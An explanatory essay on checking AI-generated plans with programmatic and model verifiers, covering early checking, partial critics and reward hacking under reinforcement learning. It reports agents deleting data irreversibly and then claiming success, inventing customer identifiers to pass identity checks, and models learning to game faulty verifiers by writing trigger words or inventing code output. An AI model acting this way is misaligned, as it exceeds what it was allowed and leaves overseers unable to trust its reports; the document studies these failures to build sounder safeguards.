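One reply is that many bad plans don't come from a misunderstanding. A model may know that a trip must stay within budget but add up the prices wrongly, and a program it wrote will catch the error. If the model misreads a rule in the same way when writing both the plan and the program, the bad plan passes, as it would have without a check. This is a good reason to add generated checks to a planning system, but not to treat them as a guarantee that its plans are correct.

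Human review is a stronger safeguard, and a written rule at least gives people something to review. But the reviewer has to know what the rule should be, and an omission is harder to spot than an error.

A different model could also write the checks. In Bhat and colleagues' system, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, while the agents ran on other models, including Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 mini. Lu and colleagues found that models catch more errors in answers from other model families, which gives some support for using a different model, although they studied models judging answers, not writing code. Changing the model wouldn't have fixed the telecom policy, since any competent reader would take "at most 2 GB" to allow 1 GB.

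The researchers discovered that error only by comparing the policy with what happened in actual tasks. People can check a single critic in the same way before relying on it, by testing it on a few plans whose correct verdicts they already know, including some that the generator would be unlikely to write. One trip with a travel day counted towards both cities would expose GPT-5's mistake.

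## Checking a plan while it is being made

The basic LLM-Modulo loop checks a plan only after it is complete. If a model misreads a map at the start of its reasoning, it may write thousands more words before a verifier catches the mistake. When the model is only writing, the delay wastes only computation. But an agent often makes bookings, makes payments and deletes data as it goes, and some of those actions can't be undone.

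*POLAR* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for such agents, points out that one mistaken action can undo hours of correct work and that no later reasoning can repair it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives an example from a test in which Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to make an archive copy of a file and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder. The model did both without asking for confirmation, deleting the archive it had just made, and then reported success. A verifier that read the log afterwards would have found the mistake only after the archive was gone.

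If an agent can write its whole plan in advance, a system can check the plan before the first action. *Soteria* (2026) does this for plans that call software tools. It verifies that every call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck halfway, and that every possible run complies with the policy. Many agents, however, choose each action only after seeing the result of the previous one. Dantas and colleagues note that a system can still check each of these actions before it runs, but not actions the agent hasn't generated yet.

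Checking a single action can take very little computation. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer, before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. All the false alarms came from comparing a command's options with the help text, which can be incomplete. This kind of check would still let through a command to delete the documents folder, because that command is valid.

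A system can also check its work between subtasks. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 divided a problem into subtasks for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini and wrote checks for each one in Python or English. A subtask that failed its checks got up to three attempts before GPT-4.1 made a new plan. The system solved 41.2% of olympiad mathematics problems, compared with 29.0% for a similar system that used a general-purpose model as the checker. It did hardly better than GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools, which solved 40.8%.

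### How interwhen follows the reasoning

interwhen, the system from Bhat and colleagues that generates verifiers from a written policy, checks the generator's reasoning as it appears. Kambhampati is one of its developers, and they call the approach "LLM-Process-Modulo".

A program like VAL can't read a model's reasoning directly, because the text mixes steps with guesses and revisions. interwhen therefore watches for simple markers. It acts after every 40 paragraph breaks in puzzles, and at each tool call or response with agents. When it needs information that isn't in a structured tool call, it can fork the model. A second copy is given the text so far and prompted for the current state, while the original continues writing.

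In a Game of 24 problem with the numbers 1, 5, 5 and 5, the model might settle on 5 × 5 − 1, which equals 24 but leaves out one of the fives. The prompt for the forked copy of the model ends with "The expression that I found till now is" and an opening brace, and the copy needs only about 20 tokens to fill in the expression. When a program detects that a five is missing, interwhen stops the original model and discards everything it has written since the fork. In its place, interwhen inserts "Wait, the expression … does not work," worded as if the model had noticed the mistake itself. The model then continues and may find 5 × (5 − 1/5).

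interwhen allows five such corrections. If the verifiers find yet another violation, it returns "No solution".

Interwhen holds back "write" actions, which change something outside the model, until the verifiers have checked them, because discarding the model's text would not reverse an action such as a payment. According to Microsoft Research's *Introducing Interwhen*, only reversible tool calls go ahead while the checks are still running.

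Each verifier returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or unknown. Suppose a shop requires refunds to go to the original payment method, and an agent proposes a refund to a card. The rule is satisfied if the order record shows that the customer paid with that card, and violated if it shows a different card. If the agent never looked up the payment, the verdict is unknown.

A verifier for partial work needs the third verdict, "unknown", because early in a task there is too little information to judge most rules. But interwhen intervenes only when a rule is violated, and it defines compliance as the absence of violations. The refund could therefore go through with the payment method unchecked, unless another rule required the agent to look it up. Treating "unknown" as a reason to wait would be safer for irreversible actions.

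### What the early checks gained

The largest improvement was on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, with the open reasoning model Qwen3-30B as the agent. For the results in the table, the agent had the customer's details from the start and handled everything itself. Success rates are averages over four runs.

| Qwen3-30B, telecom tasks | Success | Output tokens, relative to no verifiers |
|---|---|---|
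| No verifiers | 32.2% | 100% |
| Verifiers from the original policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| Verifiers from the corrected policy | 71.1% | 97% |
| The same, plus a check that all requested actions are complete | 87.7% | 97% |

The policy as supplied accounted for only 10 of the 55 percentage points. The completeness check added nearly 17, although by itself it raised success only to 38.7%. When a simulated customer also had to carry out some of the steps, the full system raised success from 24.6% to 55.3%.

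The same verifiers also improved other models, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 47.1% to 84.3% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 71.5% to 94.7%. Gains were much smaller on the travel bookings in VitaBench, where the full system raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 17.0% to 23.0% and GPT-5.4's from 55.0% to 57.7%. On AgentSafetyBench, Qwen3-30B's safety score rose from 48.8% to 72.3%, but its helpfulness on tasks it could complete safely fell from 98.2% to 89.3%.

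Bhat and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B on problems that involve no outside actions. In SpatialMap, the model answers questions about compass directions between places. In ZebraLogic, it uses clues to work out who lives in which house, and in Verina, it writes programs or specifications in Lean. In the main baseline, the model finished its answer, the same model then criticised it, and it had up to four attempts. Percentages in brackets are output tokens relative to a single attempt.

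| Qwen3-30B, % correct | One attempt | Model criticises finished answer | interwhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0 | 96.1 (116%) | 97.2 (62%) |
| Maze | 88.5 | 88.9 (120%) | 97.7 (133%) |
| SpatialMap | 74.7 | 73.9 (112%) | 84.7 (153%) |
| ZebraLogic | 95.5 | 98.5 (107%) | 98.5 (109%) |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 79.2 | 92.7 (119%) | 92.2 (103%) |
| Verina, programs | 56.1 | 53.4 (111%) | 71.6 (134%) |
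| Verina, specifications | 25.4 | 25.9 (113%) | 37.0 (127%) |

Having the model pick the best of four answers took about four times as many tokens as one attempt. It beat interwhen on ZebraLogic and, very slightly, on Game of 24, but did far worse on the other tasks.

This table compares early checks by a program with late checks by a language model, so the gains may come more from the program than from the timing. Bhat and colleagues therefore ran the same programs on finished answers only, with up to four attempts for each method. On Game of 24, both methods solved 99.5% of problems, but early checking used 69% of the tokens of a single attempt, while late checking used 106%. Part of that saving comes from interwhen prompting the model to stop as soon as the copy outputs a correct expression, rather than from catching errors.

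On Maze, early checking scored 97.9% and late checking scored 88.8%. But late checking used no more tokens than a single attempt, so it apparently never rejected an answer. The final answer is one letter from a multiple-choice list, which presumably gave the checking program no path to examine. A late check that required the whole path might do as well as early checking.

The Verina results are better evidence for checking early. Early and late checking both used the Lean compiler and a similar number of tokens, and 76.5% of programs were correct with early checking, compared with 64.0% with late checking. Some of the gain may come from feedback rather than timing, because interwhen, the early-checking method, passed the compiler's error messages to the model, while late checking only restarted the model after a failure.

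The experiments don't show how much time interwhen saves or adds. Bhat and colleagues don't report running times because the experiments shared servers, which makes delays hard to compare.

### Errors in reading the state

On the puzzles, interwhen's verifiers take as input a language model's description of the unfinished reasoning. This raises the translator problem again, with a new translation at every check.

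Measured errors were rare. Of about 12,000 maze states, the copies got 5 wrong and failed to report 15. Ordinary software read the names and arguments of 14,587 tool calls without an error. A small language model extracted 398 values from customers' messages, also without an error, but with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Bhat and colleagues don't give error rates for the other puzzles.

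The copy's answer may also differ from what the original model goes on to write. On Verina, the copy's code sometimes compiled when the final code did not. A model that is only testing the idea that the cat lives in house 2 hasn't made a mistake, even if the clues rule it out, so the ZebraLogic prompt asks the copy only for assignments that the model is "sure of".

To find out when extraction errors would make verification do more harm than good, Bhat and colleagues model reasoning as either compliant or non-compliant with the rules at each step. Without verifiers, compliant reasoning becomes non-compliant with probability $\delta$ per step, and non-compliant reasoning recovers with probability $\gamma$. In the long run, the reasoning is compliant a fraction $\gamma/(\gamma+\delta)$ of the time.

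With verifiers, let $\beta$ be the probability of detecting a violation and $\phi_{\text{fix}}$ the probability that feedback then repairs it. Let $\beta'$ be the probability that a compliant step raises no alarm, and $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ the probability that the reasoning stays compliant after a false alarm. The probabilities that the next step is compliant, starting from a compliant or a non-compliant step, become

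$$a=\beta'(1-\delta)+(1-\beta')\phi_{\text{safe}}, \qquad b=\beta\phi_{\text{fix}}+(1-\beta)\gamma,$$

and long-run compliance is $b/(1-a+b)$.

For example, with $\delta=\gamma=0.1$, unaided reasoning complies half the time. If the verifiers detect 80% of violations, feedback repairs 60% of those and there are no false alarms, compliance rises to 83%. If the verifiers also raise false alarms on 20% of compliant steps, and half of those alarms lead the model into an error, compliance is 74%, still a clear improvement. But if the false alarms continue and the verifiers detect only 20% of violations, with feedback repairing only 20% of those, compliance drops to 40%, which is worse than with no verification.

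If feedback repairs real violations at least as often as the model would on its own, only false alarms can make checking harmful. Missed violations just reduce its benefit. On two telecom rules that the researchers could check from logs, interwhen raised compliance from 62% to 100%. With values estimated from those logs, the formula gives long-run compliance of 0% without interwhen and 69% with it, which matches the direction of the change but not its size.

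The analysis also assumes the probabilities are the same at every step. If a copy consistently misreads one kind of turn in a maze, interwhen could use up all five corrections on an error the model never made.

### After a blocked action

Blocking a bad action prevents harm but doesn't complete the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The same model planned, acted and checked each action. The checks intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but after an intervention the agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none in the harder retail cases. The systems with checks also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. In many of the tasks they completed, the agents had invented a customer's identifier to get past the identity check.

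Stronger models recover more often. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which checks write actions using code and a model that answers fixed questions with probabilities, and also checks whether an agent is giving up too early. On the telecom tasks, JevAct raised the share that Claude Opus 5.5 solved in all three runs from 74.6% to 82.5%, and the other seven agents improved too. Results on airline tasks were mixed.

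JevAct gives an agent two chances to revise a write action, then carries out the next proposal without checking it. Sah and colleagues' system also accepts the last proposal after three attempts. Both approaches keep the conversation going, but an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden action will eventually carry it out. interwhen instead returns "No solution", which is less helpful to the customer but much safer when the action is irreversible.

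### Why a good step can be hard to recognise

Most of the checks described so far detect whether the agent has already broken a rule. Checking whether a partial plan can still lead to a solution would be more useful. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (May 2026), Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues proved that an efficient verifier for finished answers does not guarantee an efficient way to check whether a partial answer can still be completed correctly.

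The proof uses circuit satisfiability. A circuit takes inputs of 0 or 1, combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and produces a single 0 or 1. The task is to find inputs that produce a 1. A program can easily check a finished answer by running the circuit. Suppose the generator sets one input at a time. A step is good if some choice of the remaining inputs can still produce a 1.

Take any circuit $\psi$ with inputs $u$, and add one new input $x_0$:

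$$C(x_0,u)=x_0\lor\psi(u).$$

Setting $x_0=1$ makes the output 1 whatever the other inputs are, so the problem has a solution at the start. But if the generator's first step is $x_0=0$, the output becomes the same as that of $\psi$, so the step was good only if $\psi$ has a solution. To judge this step, a verifier must decide whether an arbitrary circuit is satisfiable. That problem is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve every case.

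Making the critic random is unlikely to help. Suppose a fast critic never rejects a good step and rejects a bad one with probability at least $\beta_0$, where $\beta_0$ isn't vanishingly small. Running it about $1.1/\beta_0$ times would catch a bad step at least two-thirds of the time. This would give an efficient randomised method for circuit satisfiability, and computer scientists also consider it very unlikely that such a method exists.

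For classical planning in general, checking whether the goal is still reachable after an action means checking whether a plan exists from the new state, which is PSPACE-complete. This is a worst-case result, and some domains are easy. In Blocksworld, every legal move leaves the goal reachable, but in Sokoban a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The difficulty arises only when some actions are irreversible, which is also when an early warning would be most valuable.

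For ZebraLogic, interwhen uses a solver to test partial assignments against the clues. This is practical because the puzzles are small, but the same solver could also find the answer without a language model. In larger problems, early checks may only be able to detect rules the plan has already broken, so a plan that passes them all can still reach a dead end.

### Committing only to observed facts

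An action that fits the rules can still fail if the agent has assumed something false. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) presents a method that lets an agent guess while it compares plans, but not when it commits to one.

Suppose a household agent has to cool an apple and put it in the microwave, but can't see the apple. A language model proposes several plans and lists the preconditions of each. The system records observed facts separately from predictions. For each unresolved precondition in turn, a predictive model that receives only the observed facts estimates the probability that the precondition holds and how uncertain that estimate is.

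If a prediction's probability is close to 50% or its uncertainty is high, the agent observes the fact directly, for example by opening the fridge. Otherwise, it records the prediction and drops any plan that conflicts with it. Before the agent commits to a plan, a verifier checks that the plan's actions fit together and reach the goal. It also checks that every precondition is either an observed fact or follows from observed facts by sound rules, and it does not accept predictions as support, however confident they are.

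If the initial facts are correct and the verifier is sound, only mistaken observations can make an approved plan fail. Let $Q$ be the set of facts observed after the start, and $\varepsilon(p)$ the largest probability that the observation of $p$ is wrong. Then

$$P(\text{the plan can be carried out}) \ge 1-\sum_{p\in Q}\varepsilon(p).$$

With ten observations, each at most 1% likely to be wrong, the plan has at least a 90% chance of working. A bad prediction can eliminate a good plan or waste time, but it can't get a bad plan approved.

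Once the published algorithm has predicted a precondition, it treats that precondition as resolved and doesn't go back to observe it. If a surviving plan depends on the prediction, the final check rejects the plan unless the fact follows from other observations, and the agent has to plan again. A last round of observations before the check would avoid this. Observing can also change the world, as opening a fridge does, so in some settings the observations would need checking first.

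Qu tested the method on 134 simulated household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark. It succeeded on 98.7%, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier system, a difference of less than one task. Removing the verifier made a larger difference, raising failures from 2% to 9% and the number of planning rounds from three to six. The method also relied on learning from failed attempts, since success rose from 88% before any such learning to about 98% after three or four rounds of it.

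## When checks for the common errors are enough

Few real planning problems come with a verifier for every requirement, and Kambhampati and colleagues didn't expect them to when they proposed LLM-Modulo. They cite NASA, where teams schedule the Deep Space Network and plan the Mars rovers' tasks on what they call a "collective human blackboard". Each critic there can give at most a "no objection" certificate. For example, an engineer who certifies that a rover's battery will last hasn't considered whether its camera will face the right rock. Stechly and colleagues expected real applications to rely on a "menagerie of partial critics" whose agreement counts as verification.

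How much anyone should trust that agreement depends on what share of the generator's errors at least one critic checks for.

### An example with three kinds of error

Suppose a model plans day trips, and 30% of its plans are correct. Another 40% go over budget, 20% reach a museum when it is closed, and 10% fail for a reason nobody has modelled, such as a street closed for a festival. Each bad plan has only one fault. Each check catches every case of its error and rejects nothing else, and the system resamples until a plan passes. The accuracy of accepted plans is then the correct share divided by the accepted share, which is the earlier formula $p/(p+q)$.

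| Errors checked | Plans accepted | Accuracy of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% |
| Unmodelled reason only | 90% | 33% |
| Opening hours only | 80% | 38% |
| Budget only | 60% | 50% |
| Budget and opening hours | 40% | 75% |
| All three | 30% | 100% |

The budget check is the one to write first. A check for the rare error adds only three points alone but 25 once the other two checks are in place. Those two remove most of the other bad plans, so the rare error accounts for a quarter of the plans that pass them, even though the model makes it no more often than before. A designer who ranks checks by how often each error appears in the model's raw output will therefore underrate the checks added last.

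In Bhat and colleagues' telecom tests, too, the check for completed actions raised success far more when used with the other verifiers than when used alone.

If 75% of accepted plans are correct, acting on them is worthwhile on average only if an error does less than three times as much harm as a success does good. A restaurant booking that is easy to cancel meets that condition, but a non-refundable flight may not.

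The example deliberately arranges the faults so that, at these error rates, the largest possible share of bad plans gets through. If the three faults occurred independently, at rates of 40%, 20% and 10%, the two common checks would give 90% accuracy. If the faults tended to occur together, the budget check would also remove many plans with a hidden fault, and accuracy would be higher still.

### What has to be true

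Checking for the common errors is enough only if most errors fall into a few kinds that a program can check. For this generator to reach 95% accuracy, no more than about 1.6% of its plans could contain unchecked errors. Errors do sometimes cluster. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests in MBPP removed about half of that benchmark's wrong acceptances. The other half was spread over the remaining tasks, where each repair would presumably remove fewer.

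Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, built a verifier to catch two common errors in plans that call software tools, which are using the wrong tool and skipping a step. They introduced errors into correct plans by swapping a tool for a similar one or by deleting or merging consecutive steps, then trained a small neural network to locate them. In every altered plan, each tool could still accept the previous tool's output, so the network had to learn errors that a simple check of data types would miss. A language model then repaired the steps that the network flagged. The paper's measure of whole-plan quality rose by 16% relative to the best alternative, and its measure of individual steps by 2%. Because the network was trained only on errors its designers thought to create, it may not detect other kinds.

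A missed error must also do little harm, be reversible, or be caught by a later check. Suppose the traveller phones ahead before leaving and discovers four out of five hidden faults in time to stay at home. Of 100 accepted plans, 75 work, the traveller abandons 20, and 5 go wrong. If abandoning a plan does no harm, acting now is worthwhile as long as the harm from a failed plan is less than 15 times the benefit of a successful one. Without the call, the limit is three times. The later check must use new information, since a second person rereading the same timetable adds very little.

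The system must be allowed to return no plan. If it always has to answer, on its hardest requests it will either return a plan that a critic has rejected or keep resampling until it produces a flawed plan that the critics fail to catch.

Finally, the mix of errors has to stay the same. A replacement model might get 50% of plans right, go over budget in 10%, miss opening hours in 10% and have a hidden fault in 30%. It would be much better than the old model by itself, but with the same two checks, only 62.5% of its accepted plans would be right, down from 75%. Teams change models often, and checks that fit one model may not fit the next, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found when they applied checks learned from GPT-4.1's outputs to Gemini's. Changing conditions can also cause new errors, and checks written in summer may not cover snow.

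### Feedback against a partial verifier

In the example, the system throws away a rejected plan and draws a new one. A backprompt instead asks the model to repair the plan, which can make accepted plans more or less reliable than resampling does. If every repair succeeded, the 60% of plans that fail a check would become correct, and 90% of accepted plans would be right. If a quarter of the repaired plans had a hidden fault, 75% of accepted plans would be right, the same as with resampling. If more than a quarter did, accepted plans would be less reliable than with resampling, although the system would still find them sooner.

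For example, a cheap hotel that satisfies the budget critic may be beyond the closed street. A team can test for such faults by comparing how often plans fail in use when they passed at the first attempt and when they passed after feedback. The comparison should cover requests of similar difficulty, since hard requests are more likely to need feedback.

### Training against a partial verifier

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the generator on plans that pass the critics. In the example, a model that learned to reproduce the accepted plans exactly would be right 75% of the time with no checks. Adding the same two checks would not improve its accuracy, because every plan would pass them, including the quarter that are wrong.

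Gaps in a verifier's coverage matter more in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which helped produce today's reasoning models, a model writes several answers to each problem and a program rewards the ones it accepts. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a minimal example of a partial verifier. The model must replace every digit in a string according to a table, but the verifier checks only the last part of the answer. An answer that is right only at the end earns the same reward as one that is right throughout, so the reward does not favor the fully correct answer.

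Several early studies were reassuring because they modelled the verifier's mistakes as random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a verifier that accepts correct answers with probability TPR and wrong ones with probability FPR, whatever the answers look like. On average, a correct answer then earns

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

more than a wrong one. If $J$ is positive, correct answers become more common and the noise mainly slows learning. If it is negative, the model gets worse. Experiments on Python tasks showed the change of direction at $J=0$. False positives still did more damage than false negatives: with $J=0.3$ in both cases, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did, compared with 20.8 for a clean verifier.

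Unlike random noise, a missing check approves the same kind of wrong answer every time, and a model can learn to produce that kind. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with small models learning to add and subtract decimals. With an exact checker, the models improved from about 20% to about 90% accuracy. The researchers then gave the checker one consistent fault at a time.

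| Fault in the checker | What the models learned | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts near misses | To get close to the right answer | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To open with "Certainly", then mostly do the sum correctly | Stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write code and invent its output | Falls almost to zero |
| Rejects answers in English | To answer in Chinese, or to confuse the language detector | Improves more slowly |

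The tolerant checker was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500. After that, almost all answers earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from. Halving the tolerance, so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, reduced the number of wrong answers it approved at the start but led to worse training. Ranking the two checkers by their error rates before training would therefore have put the worse one first. The one-sided reward seems to have pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

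*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found similar behaviour in logic puzzles. The model has to find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the verifier checks only whether the output classifies the given trains correctly. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often listed the answer for each train instead of stating a rule. GPT-5 did this, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training, did not. In controlled experiments, training with this weak check produced the shortcut, and training with a stricter check eliminated it.

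*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides the closest case to an agent following a written policy. It turns policy rules into exact rewards and compares them with seven verifiers, each faulty at a single stage. One verifier that accepted too readily reduced the true reward in every replication, and a second over-accepting verifier did more damage.

Some gaps in a verifier's coverage do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that miss real errors. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, these tests inflated the training reward by about eight points without changing accuracy on other problems, and the share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow over 800 steps. The survey also cites experiments in which incomplete grading checklists lowered performance only gradually, while checklists that rewarded the opposite of what was wanted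 ruined it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether the model can find and repeat the error. That is hard to know beforehand, and a more capable model will probably find more of these errors.

Checking the listed requirements more accurately doesn't ensure that the unlisted ones are met. In medical training runs covered by the survey, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers had not met. A strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges working without the checklist preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts.

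In the arithmetic experiments, using the exact checker once every ten steps prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The equivalent for a travel planner would be for people to investigate a sample of approved trips during training.

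This is indirect evidence about planning. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents up to September 2026. However, the mechanism requires only a generator that learns from a verifier's approval, so there is little reason to expect planners to be exempt.

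### Model judges for rules that resist code

Checks for some common errors are difficult to code. A family might reject half of a model's plans because the days are too tiring for a grandparent, and no database records that. A language model can judge whether a plan breaks such a rule, despite the error rates described earlier.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model splits an instruction into separate constraints and writes Python checks for the formal ones, such as a required keyword. It judges the others itself, and a logic solver combines the verdicts. If the code for a constraint keeps crashing, the language model judges that constraint too. This fallback is sensible, but it replaces a check by code with the model's judgment, so the user should be able to see which constraints were affected.

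*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) describes Logitext, a system that lets people mark up the logic of a document and leave the rest in English. In one content-moderation policy, a message is disruptive if it addresses a group, the group is defined by a trait such as nationality, and the message shows bias, violence or support for genocide. The language model decides whether each clause is true of a message, and a solver combines the answers into a verdict.

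Logitext can also run in reverse. The solver picks a combination of true and false clauses that satisfies the policy, and the model tries to write a message that matches it, checking and revising its own drafts. If the model fails, the solver permanently blocks that combination and picks another. Satisfiability modulo theories also makes rejections permanent, but a backprompt does not. The model may have failed only because it writes or judges badly, so Logitext's report that no solution exists is not a proof.

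Logitext had mixed results as a judge. With GPT-4o, it was more accurate than an ordinary prompt with examples on seven of ten legal and general tasks. Accuracy rose from 50% to 61% on questions about warranty periods, but fell from 72% to 33% on a supply-chain certification task. Oh and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to misjudged clauses, in cases where the model did better when it considered the whole text.

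A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, also judged each clause of the moderation policy 100 times per message. It usually gave the same verdict on a clause every time, whether right or wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. Most messages had at least one misjudged clause, but many of these errors were harmless because the clauses were alternatives joined by "or".

Requirements for a plan are mostly joined by "and", which makes judges' errors more harmful. If ten judges each check a different rule and each wrongly rejects 5% of good plans, independently of the others, they will reject 40% of good plans between them. The extra judges don't protect against misses either, because a plan with one fault gets through whenever the judge responsible for that fault overlooks it and the other nine approve. Having several judges check the same rule would help if they made different mistakes, but Gupta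 and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models provide only about two independent votes.

Model judges are also the easiest verifiers to exploit. The survey describes some that approved an answer that was just a colon. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from a small model fine-tuned as a verifier tracked GPT-4o's assessment for about 450 training steps and then diverged from it, while the reward from a rule-based verifier stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment. A model judge is therefore a reasonable last check on a plan that has passed the coded checks, provided the generator never trains on the judge's verdicts.

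### Measuring what remains

A verifier can sometimes quantify the remaining risk. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, a robot has to visit three places in order on a grid while an obstacle patrols. Each move goes as intended 70% of the time and slips to one side otherwise. A language model writes an ordered list of rules for choosing moves, and a model checker calculates the worst result those rules allow. The robot must have at least an 80% chance of reaching each goal and at least a 70% chance of avoiding the obstacle on each leg.

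For every new map, the system first tests the rules it is already using, then others it has stored, and finally has the language model write new ones. If none pass, it does not run. In the paper's running example, one set of rules gives a 79.3% chance of reaching the second goal before the third. The required chance is 80%, so the system rejects that set and gets a revised one with an 82.2% chance.

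Rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on about 90% of the test maps, most of which were larger than the ones it had seen. Testing a stored set of rules took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds to produce a new set. Feedback helped on random maps, where 91% passed with it and 77% passed when the model started again each time.

The system also abstained when it should have. In a version of Pac-Man where the chance of being caught had to stay at or below 56%, no rules passed for games longer than 20 steps. The system played 23 of 36 games and declined the other 13.

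This kind of verdict is more informative than a plain "correct", because anyone who reads the requirements knows that an approved robot may still hit the obstacle in up to 30% of runs on any one leg. But the figures hold only if the model of the world is exact. They no longer apply if the floor is wet and the robot slips more often, or if someone leaves a trolley in the corridor. In the day-trip example, a model checker could calculate the risk of a delayed train from past delays, but its model would still leave out the festival.

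A team can measure errors that nobody has modelled only by checking how approved plans turn out. If it follows up 299 randomly chosen plans and none fails, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. With 30 plans and no failures, it can claim only a rate below about 10%. The team has to start counting again after changing the generator or training it on the verifiers' approval. Follow-up can also miss some failures, such as a trip that went smoothly but left out a better museum.

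When failures occur, their causes show whether another check is worth writing. At 75% accuracy, 40 approved trips would include about ten failures. If seven of them involved closed streets, a critic that reads the city's list of road closures would raise accuracy to about 91%. If all ten had different causes, another critic would prevent few of them, and it would be better to limit what the system can book without asking.
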